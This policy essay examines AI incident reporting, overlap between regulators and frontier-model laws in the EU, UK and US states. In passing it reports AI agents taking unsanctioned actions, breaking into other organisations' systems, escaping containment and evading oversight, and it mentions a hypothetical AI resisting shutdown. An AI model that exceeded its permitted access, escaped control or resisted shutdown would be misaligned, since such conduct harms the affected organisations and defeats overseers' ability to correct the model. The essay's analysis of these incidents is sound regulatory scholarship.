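A duty to report near misses could overwhelm a regulator with reports. If one run in a million contained something reportable, every billion runs would produce 1,000 reports. The real rate may be higher in tests of dangerous capabilities. Schwab and colleagues note that in ten evaluation runs, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

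A regulator can manage much of this by setting different deadlines for different kinds of information. A company could report a few specified types of dangerous event immediately and summarise the rest each month, grouped by cause. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. A regulator might miss the pattern in 100 separate forms, whereas one report on the shared causes would be shorter and more useful.

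Deciding which events belong on the short list is harder. Gomez and colleagues tried their method, which includes a near-miss test and a way of grouping incidents, on ten cases. They marked five for international escalation and two for a lower-level alert, and discarded three, including an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison, that they had labelled a near miss. They chose the cases and judged the results themselves, and ten cases are too few to show how many false alarms the method would raise in routine use. Their work is stronger evidence of gaps in current laws than of how well a replacement would work.

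Companies also have legitimate reasons to want confidentiality. An incident report may describe a weakness that the victim has not yet repaired, or give a claimant's lawyer an admission of fault. If regulators punish companies for what they disclose, staff may investigate less. An Australian parliamentary committee proposed a compromise in its final report, which Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises. Under the proposal, regulators could not use information from certain compulsory reports to impose penalties, but could still penalise a company if they proved the facts independently. California already exempts incident reports from its public-records law.

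This resembles aviation's bargain, except that anonymity would protect AI developers less than it protects pilots. When NASA removes a pilot's name from a report, any of many thousands of pilots could have written it, but only a few companies train frontier models. Developers therefore need limits on how authorities may use their reports more than they need anonymity. Their employees are in a position more like that of pilots, and a confidential channel for them could reveal incidents that managers would rather not report. A law can protect companies that report promptly and still fine those that do not.

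The most serious objection to the existing rules is that developers judge their own incidents. Gomez and colleagues use the term "detection asymmetry" for this situation, in which the company that can see a safety problem can also decide whether to tell anyone else. Britain has the same weakness. The parliamentary committee that called for a new AI regulator listed the lack of mandatory reporting for incidents and near misses as one of ten gaps, according to the Society for Computers & Law.

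OpenAI's explanation for its delay shows that this discretion can delay a report even when a company isn't trying to hide anything. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first and had been trying to devise its own standard for notifying people. According to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026), he accepted that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". Article 73 of the AI Act already lets a provider send an incomplete first report and add the details later.

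Lawmakers can narrow companies' discretion over what to report by choosing triggers that are matters of fact. Staff can debate at length whether an incident involves "a materially increased catastrophic risk", and they may have a product to release. It is much easier to establish whether an AI system entered another organisation's computer without permission. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to decide only whether its agent had gained unauthorised access in the Medicare incident, and not how serious the incident was.

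## When does overlap between regulators protect, and when does it only cost?

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a British bank and copies its customers' records. The bank would probably have to tell its financial supervisors and the data-protection regulator, and it would want to tell the police. The bank may see this as reporting the same event three times, while a customer might be glad that three authorities could notice something the bank missed. Whether the overlap protects customers or only adds work depends on what each authority can find out for itself and whether its officials believe the problem is theirs to solve.

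### Why duplication can make government safer

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) that government needs redundant parts, as aircraft do, although reformers of public administration have often treated duplication as waste. His paper opens with a flight on which something had gone wrong with the rudder. The pilot landed safely because he could compensate with other features of the aircraft. Landau attributed the reliability of airliners to their having more safety features than a normal flight needs. He warned that nobody could detect an error in an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts", in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021).

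Arithmetic supports him. Suppose a regulator examines new AI models for a particular danger and misses it 20 per cent of the time. If a second, equally good regulator works independently, both miss the danger only 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). A third would reduce this to 0.8 per cent. A single regulator would struggle to improve that much by hiring better staff.

Suppose instead that half of each regulator's misses have a shared cause. Perhaps both rely on the developer's own test report, which leaves out the danger 10 per cent of the time, so both miss it. In the other 90 per cent of cases, each regulator independently misses the danger one time in nine, so its total miss rate is still 20 per cent. The chance that both miss it is then 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)², or about 11 per cent. A third regulator reading the same report would lower this only to about 10 per cent, and adding more could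 never bring it below 10 per cent.

A single cause can disable a system and its backups together. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the debris disabled all three of the plane's hydraulic systems. More than 100 people died. Overlapping AI regulators could fail together too, because few people can test a frontier model. Several authorities might use the same contractor or the same set of test questions, or ask the same AI model to summarise the developer's documents.

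### Why a second regulator can make the first less careful

These calculations assume that each regulator works as hard as it would alone. In August 2007, US Air Force crews mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. According to The American Scholar's *On the Brink*, nobody had checked what kind of missiles they were, because everyone assumed someone else would.

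One attentive regulator misses the danger 20 per cent of the time. If two independent regulators relaxed until each missed it 45 per cent of the time, both would miss it just over 20 per cent of the time (0.45 × 0.45), so the government would be paying for two regulators and getting slightly worse protection than one attentive regulator provides. With the shared cause added, each regulator's miss rate would have to rise only from 20 to 33 per cent for the benefit of having two to disappear.

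| Arrangement | Each regulator misses | All of them miss |
|---|---|---|
| One attentive regulator | 20% | 20% |
| Two, independent | 20% | 4% |
| Two, with half of each one's misses sharing a cause | 20% | about 11% |
| Two, independent but relaxed | 45% | just over 20% |
| Two, relaxed, with half of each one's misses sharing a cause | 33% | 20% |

The differences are also large in money. Suppose a danger has a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of harm if no regulator spots it, and a regulator that spots it can always prevent the harm. An independent second regulator would then be worth $160 million a year. One that shared half its misses with the first would be worth about $89 million. Two relaxed regulators would be worth $2.5 million a year less than a single attentive one.

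Political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear sites, as many Americans wanted after September 2001, could backfire in three ways. The guards might share a weakness, they might leave the work to one another, or managers might feel so safe that they took more risks. An extra guard could also turn out to be a thief. AI regulators face a similar risk when they share sensitive information. If ten agencies each hold a list of the software flaws a model has found, and each has a 1 per cent yearly chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak in a year is almost 10 per cent.

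Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system in *How a System Backfires*, and the results supported only two of Sagan's three effects. Shared weaknesses could make extra guards counterproductive, and guards who left the work to others made that worse, but overconfidence alone did not cause the system to backfire. Bunn replied to Sagan in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that his arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that more guards might still make a plant substantially safer. Sagan accepted this. A government can't work out how much its own regulators would relax from a simulation and a set of possible mechanisms, so the 45 per cent in the table is an illustration, not an estimate.

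Unlike guards, regulators also have policy aims of their own. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) mathematically models agencies that choose how hard to work and may disagree with the politician who assigns their task. In this model, extra agencies help the politician most when none of them shares her aims. If one does, she gains less, and several agencies may achieve less than one because each hopes the others will do the work.

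The law professor William Buzbee explained in *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003) why overlap can lead to no regulator acting at all. When many authorities could deal with a problem, the public is unlikely to blame any one of them for neglecting it. An authority that does act will probably have to share the credit, and its rule may be made ineffective by the decisions of other authorities, which it can't control. A British health official who worried about chatbots and pathogens would have all these reasons not to act, and could also reasonably think that the police, the science ministry or the AI Security Institute was better placed.

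Duplication causes problems even when everyone works hard. Companies may have to answer the same question in several formats, or receive orders they can't reconcile. A data-protection regulator might tell a developer to delete old conversations that a security agency wants it to keep for tracing attackers. Duplication can also increase false alarms. If two regulators can each block a release, and each independently blocks 10 per cent of safe models by mistake, together they will block 19 per cent.

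Most regulatory overlap is more complicated than two agencies doing the same job. The average US law gives powers to almost three executive agencies, according to research cited in *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, notes that fifteen federal agencies have a role in food safety, and that one department is responsible for salmon in fresh water and another for salmon in salt water. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, therefore distinguish redundancy from "shared regulatory space", where each agency holds part of a larger task. They doubt that merging agencies would solve the resulting problems, and favour better coordination. Their *Improving Coordination of Related Agency Responsibilities* (2012) assesses tools such as duties to consult, formal agreements between agencies and joint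 rulemaking.

Coordination can weaken the protection that overlap between regulators gives. Two agencies that agree on one questionnaire spare companies some work, but they will overlook the same things. A second regulator is worth having if it gets some of its information independently and both regulators know which of them must act. Agencies can share forms, definitions and findings while still doing some of their own tests.

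### AIG and the regulators that did not overlap

US financial supervision before 2008 is a useful test because it had so many regulators. American International Group (AIG), a large insurer, had a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, that sold credit default swaps, contracts that paid out if certain debts went bad. By 2007 these contracts covered over $500 billion of debt. As the housing market fell, the buyers demanded collateral that AIG could not provide. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion to prevent its collapse, and the government's total commitment reached about $182 billion.

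Several authorities oversaw parts of AIG:

- State regulators supervised its insurance companies, but Financial Products was not an insurance company.
- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission could do little about the swaps, because Congress had put most such contracts beyond their reach in 2000.
- The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency for savings banks, supervised the whole group because AIG owned a small savings bank.

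The OTS could question Financial Products, but did not examine the swaps seriously until it was too late. One of its officials later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for Congress, that the agency's authority over the group was meant to protect the savings bank. On this view, losses elsewhere in AIG mattered mainly if they threatened the bank. European authorities had accepted OTS supervision of the group as equivalent to their own, so they had less reason to look closely themselves.

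AIG's regulators hardly overlapped on the swaps, because only the OTS had power over both the company and the risk. The case is therefore not proof that overlapping regulators fail. A company can have many supervisors even if few of them watch a particular danger. Similarly, a frontier developer may answer to tax, privacy, competition and workplace-safety authorities without any of them examining its models.

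Clear responsibility wouldn't have been enough either. AIG's life insurers lost roughly $20 billion in 2008 after lending their securities and investing the cash collateral in mortgage debt. State regulators had full authority over those insurers but didn't stop the practice in time.

Washington Mutual, which failed nine days after the AIG rescue, was a case of real overlap. The OTS was the bank's main supervisor, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, had backup powers to examine it. The FDIC judged the bank to be in worse condition than the OTS did and pressed for a lower rating, as a second regulator should. But the inspectors general of the Treasury and the FDIC found in 2010 that the OTS had resisted giving FDIC examiners more access. An agreement between the agencies required the FDIC to show that the bank was at heightened risk before examining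 it, but the FDIC needed an examination to show this. The OTS lowered the rating only a week before the bank closed. Formal agreements of the kind Freeman and Rossi discuss can evidently make overlap less useful if they let the lead agency decide what the backup agency sees.

### What Congress built afterwards

Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and divided its work among other banking agencies. Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, use Congress's restructuring of banking regulation to show the harm of treating overlap and coordination as one question. A legislature can leave two agencies with overlapping powers and improve how they work together, or separate their powers and still make them share information.

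The same act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) to watch for dangers that no single agency would see. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and its ten voting members include the heads of the main federal financial regulators. It can collect information, recommend rules to its members and, by a two-thirds vote that includes the chair, place a financial company that isn't a bank under Federal Reserve supervision. If the council had existed in 2005, it could have used that last power to give AIG a strong supervisor.

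FSOC used this power four times. It designated the insurer AIG and the lender GE Capital in July 2013, then the insurers Prudential and MetLife over the next year and a half. MetLife sued and won in 2016. The court faulted FSOC for assuming MetLife was in distress and considering the damage that would follow without assessing how likely the distress was, and for ignoring what designation would cost the company. FSOC removed GE Capital from the list in 2016, after it had sold most of its lending business. It then released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, and has not used the power since.

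It is hard to say whether this is failure or success. GE Capital became much less dangerous to escape the designation, as Congress might have hoped. The MetLife ruling is less encouraging for anyone who wants a similar council for AI, because it required the council to assess likelihood, which is the hardest thing to estimate for a rare disaster. A law creating an AI council could avoid this problem by stating that the council may act on the size of a possible loss alone, though the council should then have to consider costs.

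FSOC's recommendations have had mixed results. In 2012 it pressed the SEC to make money market funds safer, because investors had rushed to withdraw from them in 2008. The SEC adopted reforms in 2014, but investors rushed out of some of these funds again in March 2020, and the Federal Reserve had to intervene. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2016 that FSOC lacked the authority to make up for fragmented financial regulation, partly because its members can reject its recommendations.

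In December 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a working group on AI within the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC). The group could examine how many banks and insurers depend on the same model, which no single member is well placed to find out. But FSOC can designate only predominantly financial companies, so it can't bring a frontier AI developer under federal supervision, no matter how many banks depend on that developer.

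### Coordinating AI regulators in Britain

One of the UK's two main devices for coordinating AI regulation is the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which dates from 2020. It brings together the four regulators responsible for competition, data protection, communications and financial conduct. They publish joint research, and in 2024 they opened an advice service that gave companies a single answer to questions involving more than one regulator. This reduces the cost of overlap. But the forum is voluntary and can't order a member to act. None of its members is responsible for power stations, hospitals or dangerous pathogens, so it is badly placed to notice most of the severe risks.

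The central function inside government has a broader task. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) says its staff would monitor AI risks across the economy, scan for new ones, look for gaps and help regulators whose remits or powers were inadequate. By early 2024 the government had a team working on this and planned to consult on a register of AI risks. Like FSOC, a central team can look across sectors, and it has a clearer duty to find gaps than any sector regulator has.

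But the central function can't close the gaps it finds. It has no power over AI companies, and a regulator that needs new powers would have to make a separate case for them, with its own impact assessment. The department accepted a delay between a risk appearing and any new law because it didn't want to introduce rigid requirements before analysing AI risks and existing regulation more thoroughly. That may be reasonable for a risk that grows slowly. But new law can be slow even when the gap is well known, as it was for self-driving cars, and frontier models change much faster.

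The planned staffing was also modest. The department assumed 50 people for the central functions and a 0.3 per cent increase in staff at each of 61 regulators, which is less than one extra person per regulator at an average of 300 employees. It also assumed that central support would save each regulator 0.1 per cent of its staff, or about 18 people across all 61. The 50 central staff would therefore cost more than the duplication they removed, so the case for them depends on the dangers they would find.

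### Lead agencies and the EU Omnibus

Another way to manage overlap is to name one authority as the lead. The EU did this in its Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act. When the same company provides both a general-purpose model and the AI system built on it, the Omnibus generally makes the AI Office the supervisor of both. National authorities keep some areas, including AI in regulated products. This should prevent 27 countries from each waiting for another to question a large developer. But it also gives national authorities fewer chances to catch what the AI Office misses, which is a loss while the office is so small. The WaMu case suggests keeping a backup authority with its own right to information, even when the lead makes the decisions.

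The Omnibus also changed how the AI Act combines with older product-safety laws. The original act divided these laws into two groups. For medical devices, machinery, toys and lifts, AI with a safety role had to satisfy both the AI Act and the product law if the product already needed an outside assessment. For cars, aircraft and trains, the AI Act's requirements did not apply directly, but the European Commission had to take them into account when it wrote new rules under the laws for those vehicles.

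Manufacturers objected to the double set of requirements, although the AI Act already let them combine the paperwork and use one assessor. Under a May 2026 deal between the European Parliament and the member states, machinery will be treated like cars. The Commission is to add AI safety requirements under the Machinery Regulation, and manufacturers will then have one product law to follow. Medical devices stayed under both sets of rules, but their AI Act duties were postponed until August 2028. The Commission had separately proposed in December 2025 to treat medical devices like cars too, as part of a revision of the medical-device rules. It can also limit particular AI Act duties where a product law already contains similar ones.

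For machinery, the change probably reduces protection only slightly. When one assessor reads one technical file twice, both checks can fail for the same reason, so the second set of rules was never an independent check. The Machinery Regulation also has its own requirement for outside assessment of some safety components that use machine learning. Protection now depends on whether the Commission writes the additional requirements well and on time. If they are late, inspectors will have to apply general safety rules to systems that change as they learn.

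Medical devices are a harder case. The AI Act has more detailed requirements for training data, record-keeping and human oversight than the device rules do, and checking them might reveal a fault that a clinical study missed, such as poor performance in a group the study barely included. Keeping both sets of rules has some value, but it slows the approval of useful devices.

Neither change does much about the most severe risks. A factory robot and an insulin pump might depend on the same general-purpose model, but each assessor would examine only one product. The AI Act's separate duties on developers of general-purpose models would have to deal with a fault common to both.

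### What the UK's impact assessment counted

Before the UK government chose its sectoral approach, its Department for Science, Innovation & Technology estimated the costs of three options compared with doing nothing. Under option 1, existing regulators would follow voluntary principles. Option 2, which the government preferred, would add a legal duty on regulators to consider the principles, along with the central functions. Option 3 would create a new AI regulator with binding requirements copied from the EU's draft AI Act of April 2021.

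The table gives the estimates over ten years, in 2019 prices, compared with doing nothing.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | £203.4m | £387.0m | £7,566.7m |
| Benefits in money | £35.9m | £35.9m | £56.7m |
| Net value | −£167.6m | −£351.1m | −£7,510.1m |
| Reduction in AI harms | Low | Medium | High |

The department put a price on only one benefit, the extra profit that AI companies would earn if people trusted AI more. It rated the reduction in harm as low, medium or high and left it out of the totals. On those totals, option 3 looks more than twenty times worse than option 2, but even the government's preferred option loses £351 million, so doing nothing would look best. The government evidently thought that the unpriced benefits could outweigh a loss of that size.

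The assessment discusses extreme risks, such as a future AI system with human-level abilities pursuing a harmless goal in a destructive way or resisting being switched off. It calls preparing for such risks "prudent and sensible" but doesn't estimate their probability or cost. Its discussion of benefits also mentions a "serious negative event", but the stated concern there is that customers might boycott AI products. The only harm it estimates in money is discrimination at work. It suggests that regulation might save about £100 million by reducing this harm, but the totals leave out that figure too.

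Many of the costs are also guesses. The department assumed that 80 per cent of AI companies and 10 per cent of businesses using AI would take action under option 2, and that compliance would cost each of them a tenth as much as under the EU's draft. It acknowledged in its list of assumptions that there was "no evidence to support" these figures, and it published the estimates partly to invite better ones. But one reason it gave for rejecting option 3 was that the option might cost even more than expected, and it did not consider that the harms option 3 might prevent could also be larger than expected.

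Posner's method helps show what is missing by working back from a rule's cost to the probability that would justify it. Option 2's net cost, spread over ten years at the government's discount rate, is about £41 million a year. The National Audit Office put the lifetime cost of the UK government's Covid-19 measures at £376 billion. If an AI disaster cost the same, option 2 would break even if it lowered the disaster's yearly probability by about 0.01 percentage points. Option 3 costs some £830 million a year more, so it would have to lower the probability by a further 0.22 points. If the yearly risk were only 0.1 per cent, even eliminating it would not cover option 3's extra cost. Counting deaths would make both options look better.

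Option 3 would probably have done little about such a disaster anyway. The EU's draft of April 2021 regulated uses such as exam scoring and traffic management, and set no separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. Compliance by ordinary businesses made up nearly 90 per cent of Option 3's estimated cost, because the department assumed that about 173,000 companies using AI would have to act. The new regulator, with 300 staff, accounted for about 5 per cent.

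The assessment therefore compared light rules for everyone with heavy rules for many companies. It left out binding duties for the few developers of the most capable models, which the same government proposed less than a year later. Option 3's regulator would cost about £35 million a year. Even if supervising those few developers needed a regulator that size, and compliance cost them another £35 million a year, the total would be less than a tenth of option 3's cost.

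## What do laws aimed at the most capable models add?

The European Union, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois have enacted binding duties for the few developers of highly capable models. Their laws apply to a developer because of the model it trains, whichever sector later uses that model, and require it to manage severe risks before anyone suffers harm. In the UK, such duties are still a proposal.

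Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three American laws as one template, which California adopted first and the other two states followed closely, with some additions. In the EU, the AI Act sets the legal duties, and the voluntary Code of Practice gives developers a detailed way to meet them.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Korea's framework act |
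|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety plan and audit from January 2028 | January 2026 |
| Operations used in training | More than 10²⁵ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | At least 10²⁶, plus other criteria |
| Revenue test for the main duties | None | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year | None |
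| Severe harm | No fixed number | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as California | Same as California | No fixed number |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | No | Every year | No |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
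| Power to stop a release | Yes | No | No | No | Only by ordering a developer to correct or stop a violation |

### Who has to comply

The first test under each law is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 50,000 of them would take about two months to reach the American and Korean threshold and about six days to reach the EU's.

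The difference between the thresholds matters for models somewhat behind the frontier. A common estimate of training computation is six times a model's parameters (the numbers it learns) times the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the EU's threshold but less than half of California's. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above it. Korea's extra criteria make its rule much narrower. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Korean officials accepted that no model in the world yet met them.

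The American laws add a test of the company's size. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold. A large frontier developer also had revenue of over $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliated companies. Only large developers have to write a safety plan. Smaller ones must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the act's civil penalties apply only to large developers. Illinois also limits its main penalties to large developers.

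Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a developer's work might be. Safe Superintelligence, a US start-up, had no product on sale when investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025. A company like that could train a frontier model years before it had enough revenue for the law to require a safety plan.

### Which harms count

The state laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster above the casualty or damage threshold. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

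- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

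This definition covers weapons assistance and loss of control fairly well, but cyberattacks only in part. If a criminal uses a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a power grid, and approves each important step, the developer could argue that the attack had meaningful human oversight. The definition also mostly excludes simultaneous failures. For example, a model that recommended the same fatal dose in 500 hospitals would not have helped with a weapon, committed a crime or escaped anyone's control.

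The single-incident rule also leaves out moderate harms that add up. If a model contributed to 30 separate incidents with 40 deaths each, 1,200 people would die without any incident reaching the threshold.

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk is broader. It covers risks from the most capable models that could significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no casualty threshold and does not require the harm to come from a single incident, so repeated moderate harms and simultaneous failures could both count. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's list of such risks includes weapons, loss of control and cyber offence, along with harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The disadvantage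 is that the small AI Office could spend much of its time on common harms that are easier to prove than rare disasters.

### Safety plans the developer writes for itself

California's law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework. The plan must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages risks from using its models internally.

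The law does not say what level of capability is too dangerous or which safeguards are good enough. A developer could set its danger threshold very high and still comply. New York's text requires a plan to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject (New York State Senate, 2026), whereas California's requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the two requirements as identical, and in practice the difference may be small.

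A legal duty to follow the plan makes it more than a voluntary promise, but also gives developers a reason to write it vaguely. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its plan required. Fortune reported that OpenAI denied this and called the plan's wording ambiguous. To enforce the plan, a state would have to argue about the meaning of a document that OpenAI wrote. A developer can also weaken its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

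The state laws don't require any particular test. When a large developer releases a model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part, but it can comply without using any. The AI Act goes further and requires developers to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Developers that sign the Code of Practice agree to send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards, normally before release. They also agree to use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. But they choose their own criteria for an acceptable risk. Korea requires developers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and to send the results to the science ministry.

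### What the Illinois audit checks

Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result.

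The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements for plans and disclosures, and must assess the developer's internal controls. An audit could reveal that a developer skipped a test it had promised or gave its safety staff no authority, but it might miss a dangerous model because the auditor doesn't have to test models or judge whether the plan is any good.

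The developer also chooses the auditor, which may hope for the same contract next year. The state receives a redacted copy of the report, and the text does not clearly entitle officials to the full version. They could therefore learn that the auditor found a weakness but not what it was. A simple improvement would be to let the state choose the auditor and read the full report in confidence.

The law met little opposition. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, and Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026.

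### Penalties and the power to stop a release

A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would face a maximum EU fine of $600 million. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or about 26 minutes of that developer's revenue. The developer could be penalized for several violations, but even ten maximum penalties would total less than half a day's revenue. In Korea, a developer that breaks the safety duties generally faces a fine only if it then ignores an order to correct the problem.

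The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much stricter than the final law. It prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the final law does not. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the final law also cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, and dropped the requirement to publish a safety plan before releasing a model. Similarly, California's SB 53 followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains.

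None of the three state laws gives an authority the power to stop or delay a release because a model is dangerous. In California, a developer can publish its risk summary on the day it releases the model. From 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, not the model's safety. The penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day.

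The European Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A recall works much better for a model that runs on the developer's servers than for an open-weight model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate models before their release. The extent of its powers at that stage is still in dispute.

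### What the EU AI Office has done so far

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. It sent its first formal requests for information late that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. One went to developers, whom the Commission did not name, and covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks about compliance.

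These requests are legally binding, and a company can face a fine for a false or incomplete answer. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself. It can therefore investigate a developer without waiting for an accident. SB 53 gives California's emergency office no comparable power to demand documents.

In October the AI Office began examining the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, convened the office's panel of scientific experts on 9 October and later confirmed an inquiry into the two companies. It is still disputed whether the AI Act covers models in testing, although a Commission official has said that the office will not apply the rules to a test that stays contained.

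If courts accept the Commission's argument that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, the AI Office could investigate an escape without having to show that the developer had sold the model. It still couldn't use these rules to stop a dangerous test beforehand. Press accounts up to mid-October mention no completed evaluation, corrective order or fine, but the record is too short to show whether the office will use its stronger powers.

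### Which gaps these laws close

Laws aimed at the most capable models can place AI-specific duties on a developer even if it belongs to no regulated sector. In California and the EU, the developer must also consider severe risks before anyone gets hurt. Both changes matter if, for example, an ordinary chatbot helps someone make a pathogen.

A gap closes fully only if an authority has both the duty and the power to act before harm occurs. The AI Office comes close to having both for models on the EU market. California's law mainly regulates developers' conduct, and it does more to inform state officials than to require or empower them to prevent harm. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports of critical safety incidents, and it receives summaries of risks from developers' internal use of their models, usually every three months. It has no duty to check whether a safety plan is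 adequate and can't order a developer to change one.

SB 53 had been in force for over six months when the Hugging Face attack happened, and it required OpenAI's plan to cover internal risks, including models that get around oversight. California's attorney general could investigate afterwards whether OpenAI had followed the plan, but no state official could have used SB 53 to suspend the tests.

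Whistleblowers might give officials earlier information. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, and it protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The new protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

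The thresholds leave some potentially dangerous models outside these laws. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that competed with leading American ones when it appeared in December 2024, was trained with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. The Arc Institute, a US research organisation, used about 2 × 10²⁴ to train Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences. A specialised model like this might also not count as a frontier model, which must be "designed for generality of output", even if it could help someone design a pathogen. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53's findings state that further legislation may be needed if smaller developers' models become dangerous.

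*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by researchers at Epoch AI and their colleagues, estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, developers could match today's model at California's threshold with a tenth of the computation in about 27 months. A fixed threshold would still cover new frontier models, but it would miss more and more models with abilities that had once seemed dangerous enough to regulate.

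Changing an existing model can also fall outside the state laws. Someone who downloads an open-weight frontier model and removes its safeguards with a small amount of extra training probably isn't a frontier developer under these laws, because the definition depends on how much computation the person used or intended to use. The original developer has duties but can't control the downloaded copy.

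Staffing is another weakness. California gave the work to an office that also handles earthquakes and wildfires, and SB 53 does not charge developers a fee to pay for specialists. New York is creating an office within its financial regulator. Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering its law, which is a better way to build expertise if the agency uses the money to hire people who understand the models.

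### Should a law cover uses, models or companies?

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, provided much of the template for frontier laws. It argued that regulating each use would come too late because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse after release, and models spread quickly. It proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to inform governments, and a way to enforce the standards, possibly including licences. It also suggested 10²⁶ operations as an example threshold. President Biden's order on AI used the same number three months later, and the American states and Korea have kept it.

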